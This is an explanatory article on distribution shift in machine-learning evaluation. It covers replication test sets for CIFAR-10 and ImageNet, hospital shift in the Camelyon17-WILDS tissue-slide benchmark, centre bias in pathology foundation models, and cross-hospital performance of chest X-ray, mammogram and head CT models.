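An experiment on CIFAR-10 makes it unlikely that years of tuning to the original test images explain the drop, at least on that dataset. Researchers retrained three networks five times each, holding out a different fifth of the training images each time and training on the original test images instead. A VGG network, an older convolutional design, scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out fifths and 93.6% on the original test set, but only 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1. If tuning had fitted this design to the original test images, it should have scored lower on the held-out fifths, which the field had not used to compare models.

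### Harder images

The remaining explanation is a difference between the distributions, and the three variants suggest that it lies in how many workers selected each picture. Models do better on pictures that more workers selected, so a new test set with more borderline pictures would lower every model's score without changing the ranking much.

MatchedFrequency had an average measured selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original test set, so its images should have been slightly easier, if anything. Recht and colleagues suspected that small variations in how people annotated the images caused the lower scores. They also listed object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible causes, but did not test them.

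The drop in scores on CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, is also hard to explain. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for models, about 5% of each test set, without knowing which set an image came from. They scored 0.8 points higher on the new images on average, so the new images weren't noticeably harder for people. But the study included only 115 new images, and each student's score was uncertain by about eight points or more either way. Networks trained to tell old images from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, which is consistent with guessing.

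The team also ruled out some more ordinary causes on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the original test images were near-duplicates of training images, which makes them easy, but removing them would lower a typical network's accuracy by only 0.6 points. Retuning a VGG network's training settings raised its score on the new set from 85.3% to 85.8% at best. Adding half of the new images to the training data raised a VGG network's score from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. If the new images differed in some simple, learnable way, training on half of them should have helped more, although the 1,000 added images were few compared with the 50,000 already in the training set.

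### How matching on votes makes the new set harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a likely cause in the matching step of ImageNetV2. Every picture has a true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it. Ten votes give only a noisy estimate of this frequency, so the likely true frequency for a given number of ticks also depends on which collection the picture came from.

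Suppose there are only two kinds of picture, clear ones with a true frequency of 0.9 and unclear ones with 0.5. Ten workers vote on each. A clear picture gets exactly eight votes with probability

45 · 0.9⁸ · 0.1² ≈ 0.194

and an unclear one with probability

45 · 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.044

Suppose a picture with eight votes comes from a collection that is half clear and half unclear, like an original set that people have already filtered. The chance that it is clear is 0.194 / (0.194 + 0.044), or about 82%, so its expected true frequency is 0.83. If it comes instead from a pool of raw search results in which four fifths of the pictures are unclear, the chance that it is clear is (0.2 · 0.194) / (0.2 · 0.194 + 0.8 · 0.044), or about 52%, and its expected true frequency is 0.71. With the same number of votes, the picture from the raw pool is probably harder, because a larger share of that pool's eight-vote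 pictures are unclear ones that received eight votes by chance.

The same thing happens, to different degrees, at other vote counts. If a builder replaces every picture in the half-and-half set with one from the raw pool that has the same vote count, only about 43% of the new set is clear, and its average true frequency falls from 0.70 to 0.67. A model that recognizes 90% of clear pictures and 50% of unclear ones in both sets would score 70% on the old set and 67% on the new one, entirely because the new set has fewer clear pictures.

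The matching procedure makes the votes average 0.70 in both sets, so comparing those votes can't reveal the problem. Finding the difference would require collecting new votes on the chosen pictures.

More votes per picture reduce the bias but never quite remove it. Engstrom and colleagues worked this out for a simple case in which true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the raw pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans towards higher values, in the original set. After matching on n votes, the new set follows a mixture:

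n / (n + α + β) · original distribution + (α + β) / (n + α + β) · raw pool distribution

With α = β = 2, ten votes leave the raw pool with a weight of 29%, and forty votes leave it with 9%.

To see whether this had happened to ImageNetV2, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers on each image in ImageNetV2 and in part of the original validation set. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, whereas ImageNetV2 had previously been two points ahead.

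Both new averages are well above the old ones. The researchers had paid workers more, accepted only workers with a good record and put more real ImageNet pictures in each grid, so they also looked for the bias in the old votes. They redid the matching with five votes per picture and kept the others as a check. The rebuilt set averaged 0.71 on the votes used for matching, the same as the original, but 0.69 on the votes kept back. Using five votes instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noise in the votes was the cause.

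### How much of the drop remains

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would have scored if ImageNetV2 had the same mix of true selection frequencies as the original set. For each true frequency s, they needed a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 pictures with that frequency and the density p₁(s) of such pictures in the original set:

corrected accuracy = ∫ P(correct | s) · p₁(s) ds

The true frequency s can't be observed directly, so three methods were used to correct for the bias. Treating the 40 fresh votes as exact reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. This correction is too small because 40 votes are still noisy, which leaves a milder form of the same bias. The jackknife, which estimates such a bias by leaving out one vote at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. The most detailed method fitted smooth curves to the hidden true frequencies and to accuracy at each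 frequency. It left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0, or about 30% of the drop.

I trust the direction of this correction more than the exact figure. The margin of 1.5 points covers random variation in the data but not error from fitting curves of the wrong shape, although the result held up when the researchers varied the number of parameters. They also think the true remainder may be smaller, for two reasons. Some workers tick more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, which adds noise that the method leaves out. Also, two groups of workers, years apart, approved the original images, but only one group approved the new ones.

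The remaining drop could come from another shift or from overfitting. After the correction, each point gained on the old test set corresponds to a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so the drop is no longer clearly smaller for newer models. This slightly weakens the argument against overfitting, but newer models still show no sign of a larger drop.

Engstrom and colleagues' result mostly supports the explanation that the new images are harder, since it shows how harder images got into the set. It also makes the drop look less surprising. Recht and colleagues presented the drop as a failure under nearly identical conditions, but the conditions were less alike than the votes suggested.

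There is still a case for treating the drop as a failure of the models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), co-written by three of the four makers of ImageNetV2, argues that an ideal classifier would have no substantial gap between the original test set and ImageNetV2, because people have checked the labels in both. It cites an experiment in which people classified images from both sets about equally well.

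A worker scanning 48 small pictures may skip one that they could name after a proper look. If this is why workers tick ImageNetV2 pictures less often, then ImageNetV2 contains fewer obvious pictures, and models handle the less obvious ones worse than people do.

The matching bias can't explain the drop of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1, which was built by matching keywords that could be looked up exactly. That drop still lacks a good explanation.

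### Changing the training set instead

ImageNetV2 keeps the training data and replaces the test images. In *SELECT*, Feuer, Xu and colleagues (2024) did the reverse by assembling five alternatives to ImageNet's training set and training identical networks on each. The alternatives use the same class names but different ways of finding and labelling the images. Together with the original training set, they form ImageNet++, and SELECT is the accompanying set of tests.

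Two of the alternatives use CLIP to search LAION's web images, either for pictures similar to ImageNet's or for pictures that fit a class name. Another reuses human-labelled photographs from OpenImages, a large public collection. The remaining two contain pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from ImageNet photographs or from class names. The last column below shows average accuracy over ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

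| Training images | Number | ImageNet validation accuracy | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 33.4% |
| LAION, searched by image | 0.8 million | 59.6% | 23.2% |
| LAION, searched by class name | 1.0 million | 55.7% | 26.0% |
| OpenImages | 1.2 million | 42.3% | 21.8% |
| Generated from ImageNet images | 1.2 million | 25.2% | 11.4% |
| Generated from class names | 1.2 million | 23.7% | 10.1% |

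Even the best alternative to ImageNet's original curation lowered the score on the validation set by 18 points. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the original curation is still the best available. The comparison favours ImageNet somewhat, since the validation images come from the same project as its training images, and ImageNetV2 follows the same procedure.

The ranking of the alternatives also depends on the test. Searching LAION by image works better than searching by class name on the validation set, but worse on the shifted sets. Feuer and colleagues suggest that searching for a name such as "polar bear" finds more varied pictures, while searching with ImageNet's photographs mostly finds similar ones. OpenImages trails the image search by 17 points on the validation set but by only 1.4 on the shifted sets. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks for 11 other tasks, OpenImages had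 the highest average score of the six, 44.1% compared with ImageNet's 41.2%.

OpenImages' low validation score seems to have more to do with the number of images per class than with what the photographs look like. Many of its classes have few images, while ImageNet's are nearly balanced. Feuer and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of the two. A model trained on a mixture with 53% of its images from OpenImages and no class short of images scored 69.2% on the validation set, compared with 74.5% for ImageNet alone. Another mixture had a similar share from OpenImages (56%) but too few images in most classes, and the model trained on it scored only 30.4%. The second mixture was also smaller (683,000 images compared with 1.2 million), but size is unlikely to be the main reason, because a model trained on a third mixture with only 452,000 images, 80% of them from OpenImages, scored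 33.0%.

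## How is a shift between hospitals built into a benchmark of tissue slides?

Each hospital prepares and scans tissue samples a little differently. Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset in the WILDS benchmark, tests whether a model can detect tumour tissue despite these differences. The model is trained on tissue from three hospitals and tested on tissue from a hospital that is not in the training data.

### How a dataset gets into WILDS

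Koh and colleagues set three conditions for including a dataset. The shift had to make standard models perform much worse on the test data. The split between training and test data had to match a real use, which they determined with experts in each field. The training data also had to offer "potential leverage", their term for information that a better method could use to reduce this drop in performance. An example is data from several hospitals, with each example marked with its hospital. The problem only has to look solvable, so a dataset can meet this last condition before anyone has solved it.

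Some candidates did not qualify for the benchmark. In a dataset of police stops in New York, models predicted whether a stopped pedestrian carried a weapon, and their performance differed widely between racial groups and locations. Training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help, so the shift did not cause these differences. In a dataset on proteins that bind to DNA, no model could fit all the cell types at once, even when the training data included them. Several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews did not qualify because they reduced accuracy too little.

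Under the first condition, WILDS left out shifts found to be harmless, so it can't be used to estimate how often real shifts do harm.

### From tissue slides to labelled patches

The tissue comes from the Camelyon17 challenge, which had 1,000 slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists had outlined the tumours in only 50 of these slides, ten per hospital, and Koh and colleagues used those 50. The original challenge had no shift between hospitals, since all five appeared in both its training and test data.

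A slide is a thin slice of tissue that a laboratory stains with dyes and then scans. The scan can take up several gigabytes, so Koh and colleagues cut it into small squares called patches. They first reduced the scan to a quarter of its width and height, which leaves about one micrometre per pixel, then took 96-by-96-pixel patches at steps of 32 pixels. Each patch spans about a tenth of a millimetre of tissue, but its label depends only on the central 32-by-32-pixel square. A patch counts as tumour if any pixel of that square lies inside a pathologist's outline, and as normal if the square has no tumour and at least 20% normal tissue. They discarded the other patches, which are mostly background.

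Because normal tissue is far more common than tumour, Koh and colleagues kept almost all the tumour patches and drew normal ones at random until every hospital had equal numbers of both in each part of the dataset. Guessing scores 50% at every hospital, and there is no prevalence shift between hospitals. Recognizing the hospital also doesn't help a model, since half of each hospital's patches show tumour.

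| Part | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Shifted validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Shifted test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

The hospitals may differ in their staining, scanners and patients. Staining is the main source of variation, according to earlier work that Koh and colleagues cite. They chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the test is probably harder than it would be with a randomly chosen hospital.

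The in-distribution patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches share two thirds of their area. A high in-distribution score therefore shows that the model can label new spots on slides it was trained on. Slides from new patients at the same hospitals might be harder, but the dataset has no other slides from those hospitals to test this, so some of the gap between hospitals could be due to differences between patients.

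### The drop, and a check with one extra slide

Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, from scratch ten times and averaged the results. It scored 93.2% on the in-distribution patches, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. The 22.9-point drop between the in-distribution patches and the test hospital is large for a task with two classes, because it reduces the network's margin over guessing from 43 points to 20.

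To check that the test hospital's images weren't just harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides, picked at random, into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Training on tissue from that hospital produced the gain. The amount of data can hardly explain it, because the extra slide held about 6% of the test patches and enlarged the training set by less than 2%.

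At least half of the 22.9 points therefore seems to come from the shift. The cause of the remaining ten or so is less clear. One slide can't represent a whole hospital, so more slides might have closed the gap further. But the test tissue could also be somewhat harder to classify, and the in-distribution score is probably too high. Koh and colleagues tried only one slide, and a different one might have helped more or less.

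### Ten runs of the same model

The accuracies behind these averages vary widely with the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of the training images. When only the seed changed, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 at the validation hospital. Koh and colleagues therefore ask anyone who submits a result on Camelyon17-WILDS to train with ten seeds, rather than the three they ask for on the other datasets.

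Some of the runs did well at the test hospital, but choosing the network with the best score at the validation hospital is not a reliable way to find them. Networks with similar validation scores had very different test scores, partly because Koh and colleagues stopped training each network when its validation accuracy peaked, which makes the validation scores more alike. The test hospital's tissue also looks more unusual than the validation hospital's, so a network that handles the validation slides can still fail on the test slides.

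Using patches from the validation hospital to select the model still helped somewhat. When Koh and colleagues chose training settings and stopping points with in-distribution patches instead, test accuracy averaged 65.8%, 4.5 points lower. In-distribution accuracy rose to 98.7%, so the gap grew from 22.9 to 32.9 points. The size of the gap thus depends heavily on how a developer picks the model, even when the data and architecture are fixed.

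The spread between seeds makes small improvements very hard to establish. Suppose two methods are equally good and each has a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If a researcher trains each with three seeds, their averages will differ by five points or more about a third of the time. With ten seeds each, this happens about 8% of the time. Reporting only the best of three runs would raise a method's score by around five points without any real improvement.

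Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with three methods that use the hospital labels. CORAL penalizes differences between hospitals in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. IRM penalizes features that would need a different final classifier at each hospital. Group DRO concentrates on the training hospital with the highest loss. The table gives average accuracy over ten seeds, and the standard deviation at the test hospital.

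| Training method | Test hospital | Standard deviation there | Validation hospital | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3% | 6.4 points | 84.9% | 93.2% |
| Group DRO | 68.4% | 7.3 points | 85.5% | 93.7% |
| IRM | 64.2% | 8.1 points | 86.2% | 91.6% |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 7.7 points | 86.2% | 95.4% |

CORAL scored higher than ordinary training on both validation sets but 10.8 points lower at the test hospital. That gap is more than three times its standard error, so variation between random seeds alone is unlikely to explain it. Group DRO's deficit of 1.9 points is well within that variation.

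The test set also has only ten slides, all from one hospital, and running more seeds doesn't fix that. A method that outperforms others on it may work well only on that hospital's stain. I would want to see a method outperform others at several hospitals absent from its training data before calling it more robust to hospital shift in general. Koh and colleagues also warn that a single outside hospital may be insufficient.

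### Do pathology foundation models still encode the hospital?

The networks above learned from 30 slides, but many developers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained without labels on thousands to millions of slides. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called features, and a user trains a small classifier on them. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* suggests that such models might perform better at a new hospital because their training slides already come from many laboratories and scanners. It also cites a clinical comparison in which performance still varied appreciably between sites.

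de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection. The patches covered five cancer types and five medical centres. Simple classifiers trained on the features named the centre with 93–99% accuracy and the cancer type with only 69–83%. The two tasks aren't equally hard, though. A small patch may contain too little to identify the cancer, while a laboratory's stain colours nearly everything.

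They also looked at which patches a model places close together. For each patch they took the 50 others with the most similar features and computed a robustness index over the whole dataset:

robustness index = neighbours of the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

If 30 of the 50 share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

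To see whether this affected predictions, de Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. They examined its mistakes on breast and colon cancer, the two types with patches from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest such neighbours did, so many errors came from matching patches by the look of their laboratory's slides.

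De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression tended to fail on the same patches that the neighbour method got wrong because of the centre, although logistic regression weighs the features and could in principle ignore those that reflect the centre. I find this less convincing, because those patches may just be hard to classify. All five centres also appeared in both training and test data, so the experiment can't measure how much accuracy falls at a new centre.

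### Later and larger tests

PathoROB, a benchmark published in June 2026, extends this work to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that developed it with the company Aignostics, a slide's hospital can be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. Larger models with more diverse training data did best, as did models trained on both images and text reports. Aignostics also builds pathology models and uses PathoROB to promote one of them, so independent tests are especially useful.

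*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) proposes a robustness measure. PathoROB's robustness index differs from the earlier ratio of the same name. PathoROB's index compares only two kinds of neighbour, those with the same biology from another centre and those with different biology from the same centre. Patches with neither kind nearby drop out of the score, which excludes between 54% and 90% of PathoROB's Camelyon patches, depending on the model.

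Grisi and colleagues instead search outwards from every patch until they find five neighbours of each kind, then compare the average distances. The resulting margin lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when patches with the same biology are closer, and negative when patches from the same centre are. These are some of their results on 20,400 Camelyon patches:

| Model | Tumour accuracy | Centre accuracy | Median margin | Patches with no positive margin |
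|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L identify tumour equally well, but the centre dominates Hibou-L's features for almost every patch and CONCH's for fewer than a quarter. Measuring accuracy only on familiar hospitals would not reveal this difference. Even a network with no pathology training can pick up differences between centres. DINOv2-B learned from ordinary photographs, yet the centre can be identified from its features 91% of the time. Its median margin is higher than that of 11 of the 20 pathology models.

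### When the encoded hospital costs accuracy

A model can encode which hospital a slide came from without making more mistakes. The risk of mistakes is greatest when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the data used to train the final classifier. If one hospital supplies mostly cancer and another mostly healthy tissue, the hospital's stain becomes a shortcut for predicting the diagnosis. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. Grisi and colleagues found that models with higher median margins lost less accuracy to such shortcuts.

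Camelyon17-WILDS balances the classes within each hospital, so a model can't learn to predict the diagnosis from the hospital, yet accuracy still fell by 22.9 points at a new hospital. A sound evaluation therefore needs to test models at a new hospital and also test models trained on data in which hospital and diagnosis are linked.

Two common ways to reduce differences between hospitals are to recolour the images to a shared standard and to adjust the features so that they vary less by hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites results from the PathoROB team in which combining both methods did not eliminate the drop in performance across centres. de Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly remove the hospital's effect afterwards, because hospitals treat different patients and some differences between their slides are biological.

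Further training the foundation model itself looks more promising. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that this raised PathoROB's index from 0.72 to 0.87 on average across ten models and improved their performance on other pathology tasks. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.47 to 0.84, with no substantial loss in how well its features grouped patches by biological class. Both results come from the methods' developers, and a higher index is only indirect evidence of better accuracy at hospitals absent from the model's training data.

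## How well do X-ray and scan models carry over to other hospitals and populations?

The tissue slides in Camelyon17 came from five hospitals in one country. Chest X-rays allow a broader test, because researchers have published very large collections from four hospitals, three in the United States and one in Spain. Anyone can train a model on one collection and test it on the others. In one such test, many models did little better than guessing at a new hospital, but in others, models kept most of their performance.

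### Four public collections of chest X-rays

Much of the research on chest X-ray models relies on the same four datasets, which Rafferty and Rajan (2025) describe and compare in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Collection | Hospital | Years | X-rays | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 |
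| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | About 65,000 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | – | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | About 67,000 |

The datasets also differ in how ill and how old their patients are. According to *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues, 2025), MIMIC-CXR contains mainly critically ill inpatients, while CheXpert also includes outpatients. Among the X-rays that Rafferty and Rajan used, 63% of those from PadChest showed people over 65, compared with 12% of those from ChestX-ray14.

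Most of the labels come from programs that processed the reports radiologists had written for patient care. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert used the CheXpert labeller, a set of rules that searches a report for 14 labels and marks each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. A similar program labelled ChestX-ray14. For PadChest, radiologists labelled 27,593 studies by hand, and a text classifier trained on those studies labelled the rest, according to *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025).

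The programs often misread negation. Rafferty and Rajan show a MIMIC-CXR report that the labeller marked as pneumonia, although the report concluded that there was nothing to suggest it. The collections also differ in how they record doubt. CheXpert keeps "uncertain" as a separate value, whereas ChestX-ray14 often converts it to yes or no, so the same report could receive different labels.

To check the labels, two radiologists reviewed 120 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 for each of six labels. One radiologist agreed with 52% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59%, and both agreed with about half of the CheXpert labels. For pneumonia, agreement was between 15% and 45%. At least one radiologist rejected the label of 70 CheXpert images, and in 64 of these cases the original report supported the radiologist, so the labeling program had usually misread the report.

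These figures overstate the error rate for a whole collection, because the sample had as many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) as "no finding". In a whole collection "no finding" is far more common, and the radiologists accepted that label at least 75% of the time. They also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Still, a model that recognized disease perfectly would be marked wrong on many of these X-rays. If a model had learned one labeller's mistakes, it would score well on images labelled the same way and worse on images from elsewhere.

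### How the cross-hospital test works

Rafferty and Rajan first had to give the four collections the same labels. They chose "no finding" and five diseases: pneumonia, pneumothorax, enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and lung cancer. They left out vague labels such as "infiltration". The cancer label matches least well, because it stands for "lung lesion" in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert but for "mass" or "nodule" in the other two, and not every nodule is cancer.

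They kept only X-rays in which the beam passes through the patient from back to front. This removes one large difference between hospitals, since portable machines usually take the picture from front to back. They then thinned out the more common classes with one-sided selection, which in its standard form also removes common-class images that closely resemble rare-class ones. Because they did this before setting aside the test images, the test sets are probably easier to classify than a hospital's real X-rays and contain different proportions of disease.

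Each collection had between 14,180 and 35,892 X-rays left. Rafferty and Rajan used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same part. They trained seven convolutional networks on each collection, using a single random seed, and tested every network on all four test sets.

Some of their measures need a threshold. For each disease, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on validation images from the training hospital, then kept it everywhere. F1 combines positive predictive value (PPV) with sensitivity:

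F1 = 2 · PPV · sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

They also report AUPRC, the area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the disease's prevalence. In each collection, the six label counts add up to roughly the total number of X-rays, so a random ranking's AUPRC would average about one sixth, or 0.17, across the labels.

### Scores near chance at a new hospital

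At the hospital where they were trained, the networks had average AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.94 across the six labels. At other hospitals, 31 of the 84 scores were below 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The table shows the median AUROC of the seven networks.

| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
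| MIMIC-CXR | 0.873 | 0.510 | 0.499 | 0.700 |
| CheXpert | 0.631 | 0.824 | 0.550 | 0.612 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.637 | 0.516 | 0.913 | 0.873 |
| PadChest | 0.538 | 0.593 | 0.808 | 0.941 |

The drop in performance depends heavily on which hospitals supply the training and test data. Networks trained on ChestX-ray14 lost only 0.04 on PadChest but fell to near chance on CheXpert. The drop was even clearer in AUPRC, where networks trained on PadChest scored 0.72–0.82 on PadChest but 0.16–0.25 on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, not far from the 0.17 of a random ranking.

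Part of the drop in scores between datasets comes from some test sets being harder than others. PadChest networks scored 0.348 lower on CheXpert than on PadChest, but networks trained on CheXpert itself only reached 0.824 there. The PadChest networks scored 0.231 below that, so about a third of their drop reflects harder X-rays or noisier labels. In the opposite direction, the drop understates the loss from training on a different dataset. CheXpert networks scored 0.212 lower on PadChest than on CheXpert, but 0.329 lower than networks trained on PadChest.

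Fixed thresholds caused many errors even where a model still ranked X-rays well. A ResNet-50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUROC of 0.914 on that dataset and 0.882 on PadChest. But its average specificity fell from 0.755 to 0.175, so on PadChest it wrongly flagged more than four fifths of the X-rays without a given finding. On MIMIC-CXR, its specificity was 0.001. Rafferty and Rajan argue that hospitals can rarely recalibrate thresholds when they adopt a model from elsewhere. However, an AUROC of 0.882 means that a much better threshold for PadChest must exist, and a hospital with a few hundred labelled X-rays could look for one.

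Some of the near-chance results are hard to explain as ordinary differences between hospitals. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert come from the same country and were labelled by the same program, and the test used the same X-ray view from both, yet networks trained on MIMIC-CXR had a median AUROC of 0.510 on CheXpert. Rafferty and Rajan point out that the collections' makers reduced image size and adjusted contrast in different ways before release. This could impair a network trained only on images prepared in one way, though they did not test how much it contributed.

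The scores also varied widely between networks. Two networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored 0.873 and 0.875 on that dataset, but one scored 0.841 on PadChest and the other 0.485. Each was trained with only one seed, so we can't tell whether the difference came from the networks' design or from chance. Koh and colleagues' tissue networks varied widely at a new hospital when only the seed changed. PadChest also has just 48 X-rays labelled as pneumothorax, about five of them in the test set. The pneumothorax score, one of six averaged for each PadChest result, is therefore very uncertain, but this can't account for a difference of 0.36.

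The overall finding of a large loss is based on 84 results and is fairly reliable for this set-up, but any single cell of the table is much less certain.

### Milder losses elsewhere

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested two public DenseNet-121 networks on all 22,433 official test images from ChestX-ray14. The network trained on CheXpert had an average AUROC of 0.733, and the one trained on MIMIC-CXR had 0.714. Rafferty and Rajan's medians for the same pairs of collections were 0.550 and 0.499.

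The two results are not directly comparable. Badea and colleagues averaged over five findings, and only two of these, enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, were among Rafferty and Rajan's six labels. Badea and colleagues also used the official test set without thinning out common classes. Neither difference obviously explains a gap of about 0.2, so a model moved to NIH images does not necessarily do no better than guessing.

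The networks from other hospitals still scored below 0.75, the minimum Badea and colleagues had set in advance for their main experiment. It is unclear how much of this shortfall comes from the change of hospital. In a later experiment, Badea and colleagues used ChestX-ray14's own training images to fit simple classifiers to the features of two networks trained on everyday photographs. These classifiers scored 0.765 and 0.772 on 2,000 of the test images, only slightly more than the networks from other hospitals. A network trained fully on ChestX-ray14 would probably do better, but the small difference suggests that it is hard to score well on these five findings even after training on NIH images.

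Chandrashekar and colleagues took a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 259,361 X-rays of outpatients at the Boston Veterans Healthcare Administration (VA), taken from 2010 to 2022. The VA patients were generally less ill than those in MIMIC-CXR, and 93% were male, compared with 52% in MIMIC-CXR. As a baseline, they used X-rays from 293 MIMIC-CXR patients who were not in the training data.

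| Finding | AUROC, held-out MIMIC-CXR | AUROC, VA |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.894 | 0.920 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.813 | 0.868 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.793 | 0.753 |
| Pneumonia | 0.713 | 0.683 |
| Fracture | 0.714 | 0.619 |
| Support devices | 0.876 | 0.793 |
| Widened central chest | 0.727 | 0.519 |

Across all 14 labels, the average fell from about 0.78 to 0.74. Only the losses on support devices and enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central chest) were statistically significant, and four labels improved. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that there was little domain shift for most labels, but their baseline had too few MIMIC-CXR patients to show that. With so few patients, even the drop of 0.095 on fractures, which would matter to a clinic, was not significant.

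The VA X-rays may also have been easier. Chandrashekar and colleagues suspect that outpatients, X-rayed in a controlled setting, gave clearer images than critically ill people X-rayed with portable machines. If so, the clearer images could have offset a real loss in performance from the change of hospital. A second network trained on VA images would have settled this, but the study did not include one.

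Changing the labels changed some scores more than changing the hospital did. When Chandrashekar and colleagues relabelled the VA reports with CheXbert, a neural network that does the same job as the CheXpert labeller, the AUROC rose from 0.753 to 0.862 for an enlarged heart and from 0.683 to 0.755 for pneumonia, even though the X-rays and the model's outputs were the same. Any cross-hospital gap of less than about 0.1 could therefore come from a difference in labelling.

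The year of the X-ray made the largest difference among the subgroups the study examined. For 12 of the 14 labels, AUROC fell in the years 2020 to 2022. The model was trained on X-rays from 2011 to 2016, so its training data were ageing, but the pandemic also changed who came for an X-ray and why. The study can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether scores fell at the original hospital too, because the dates in MIMIC-CXR are disguised to protect patients. A model that does well when a hospital first tests it can evidently still get worse there later.

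### Breast and head scans

The diagnosis in a mammogram study can come from a biopsy, which removes much of the doubt about labels. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, trained three networks on lesions from Duke University and tested them on 103 images from 58 patients at Emory University. The networks' AUROCs for telling malignant from benign lesions fell from 0.84 to 0.74, from 0.88 to 0.69 and from 0.88 to 0.80. The average drop was 0.12, but with so few patients, each network's 95% confidence intervals for the two hospitals overlapped.

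The same networks also classified the edge of each lesion, for example as smooth or spiky, which is a matter of judgement. Their losses on this task were about 0.3. A single radiologist had labelled all the edges at Duke, while several had labelled those at Emory during routine screening. The much smaller loss on the biopsy-confirmed label is a sign that annotation shift caused part of the loss on edges. Other things also changed, including the machines, which were mostly GE for Duke's test images and all Hologic for Emory's.

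Moffett and colleagues also had images of 449 lesions from iCAD, a company that sells software for detecting breast cancer. Only two of these lesions were benign, which is too few for a meaningful AUROC.

Ranking accuracy fell less on head CT scans. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation* (Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina, 2026) trained a model to detect bleeding inside the skull on scans from three institutions in the United States and Brazil. The model's AUROC was 0.980 on held-out scans from those institutions, 0.914 on 75 scans from a hospital in Iraq and 0.905 on 472 scans from centres in New Delhi.

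An AUROC above 0.9 at such different places is a good result. It may have helped that bleeding on a CT scan is a clearer target than pneumonia on an X-ray, and that at least two radiologists read every outside scan. Training on data from three institutions may have helped too, but the study has no single-hospital model for comparison.

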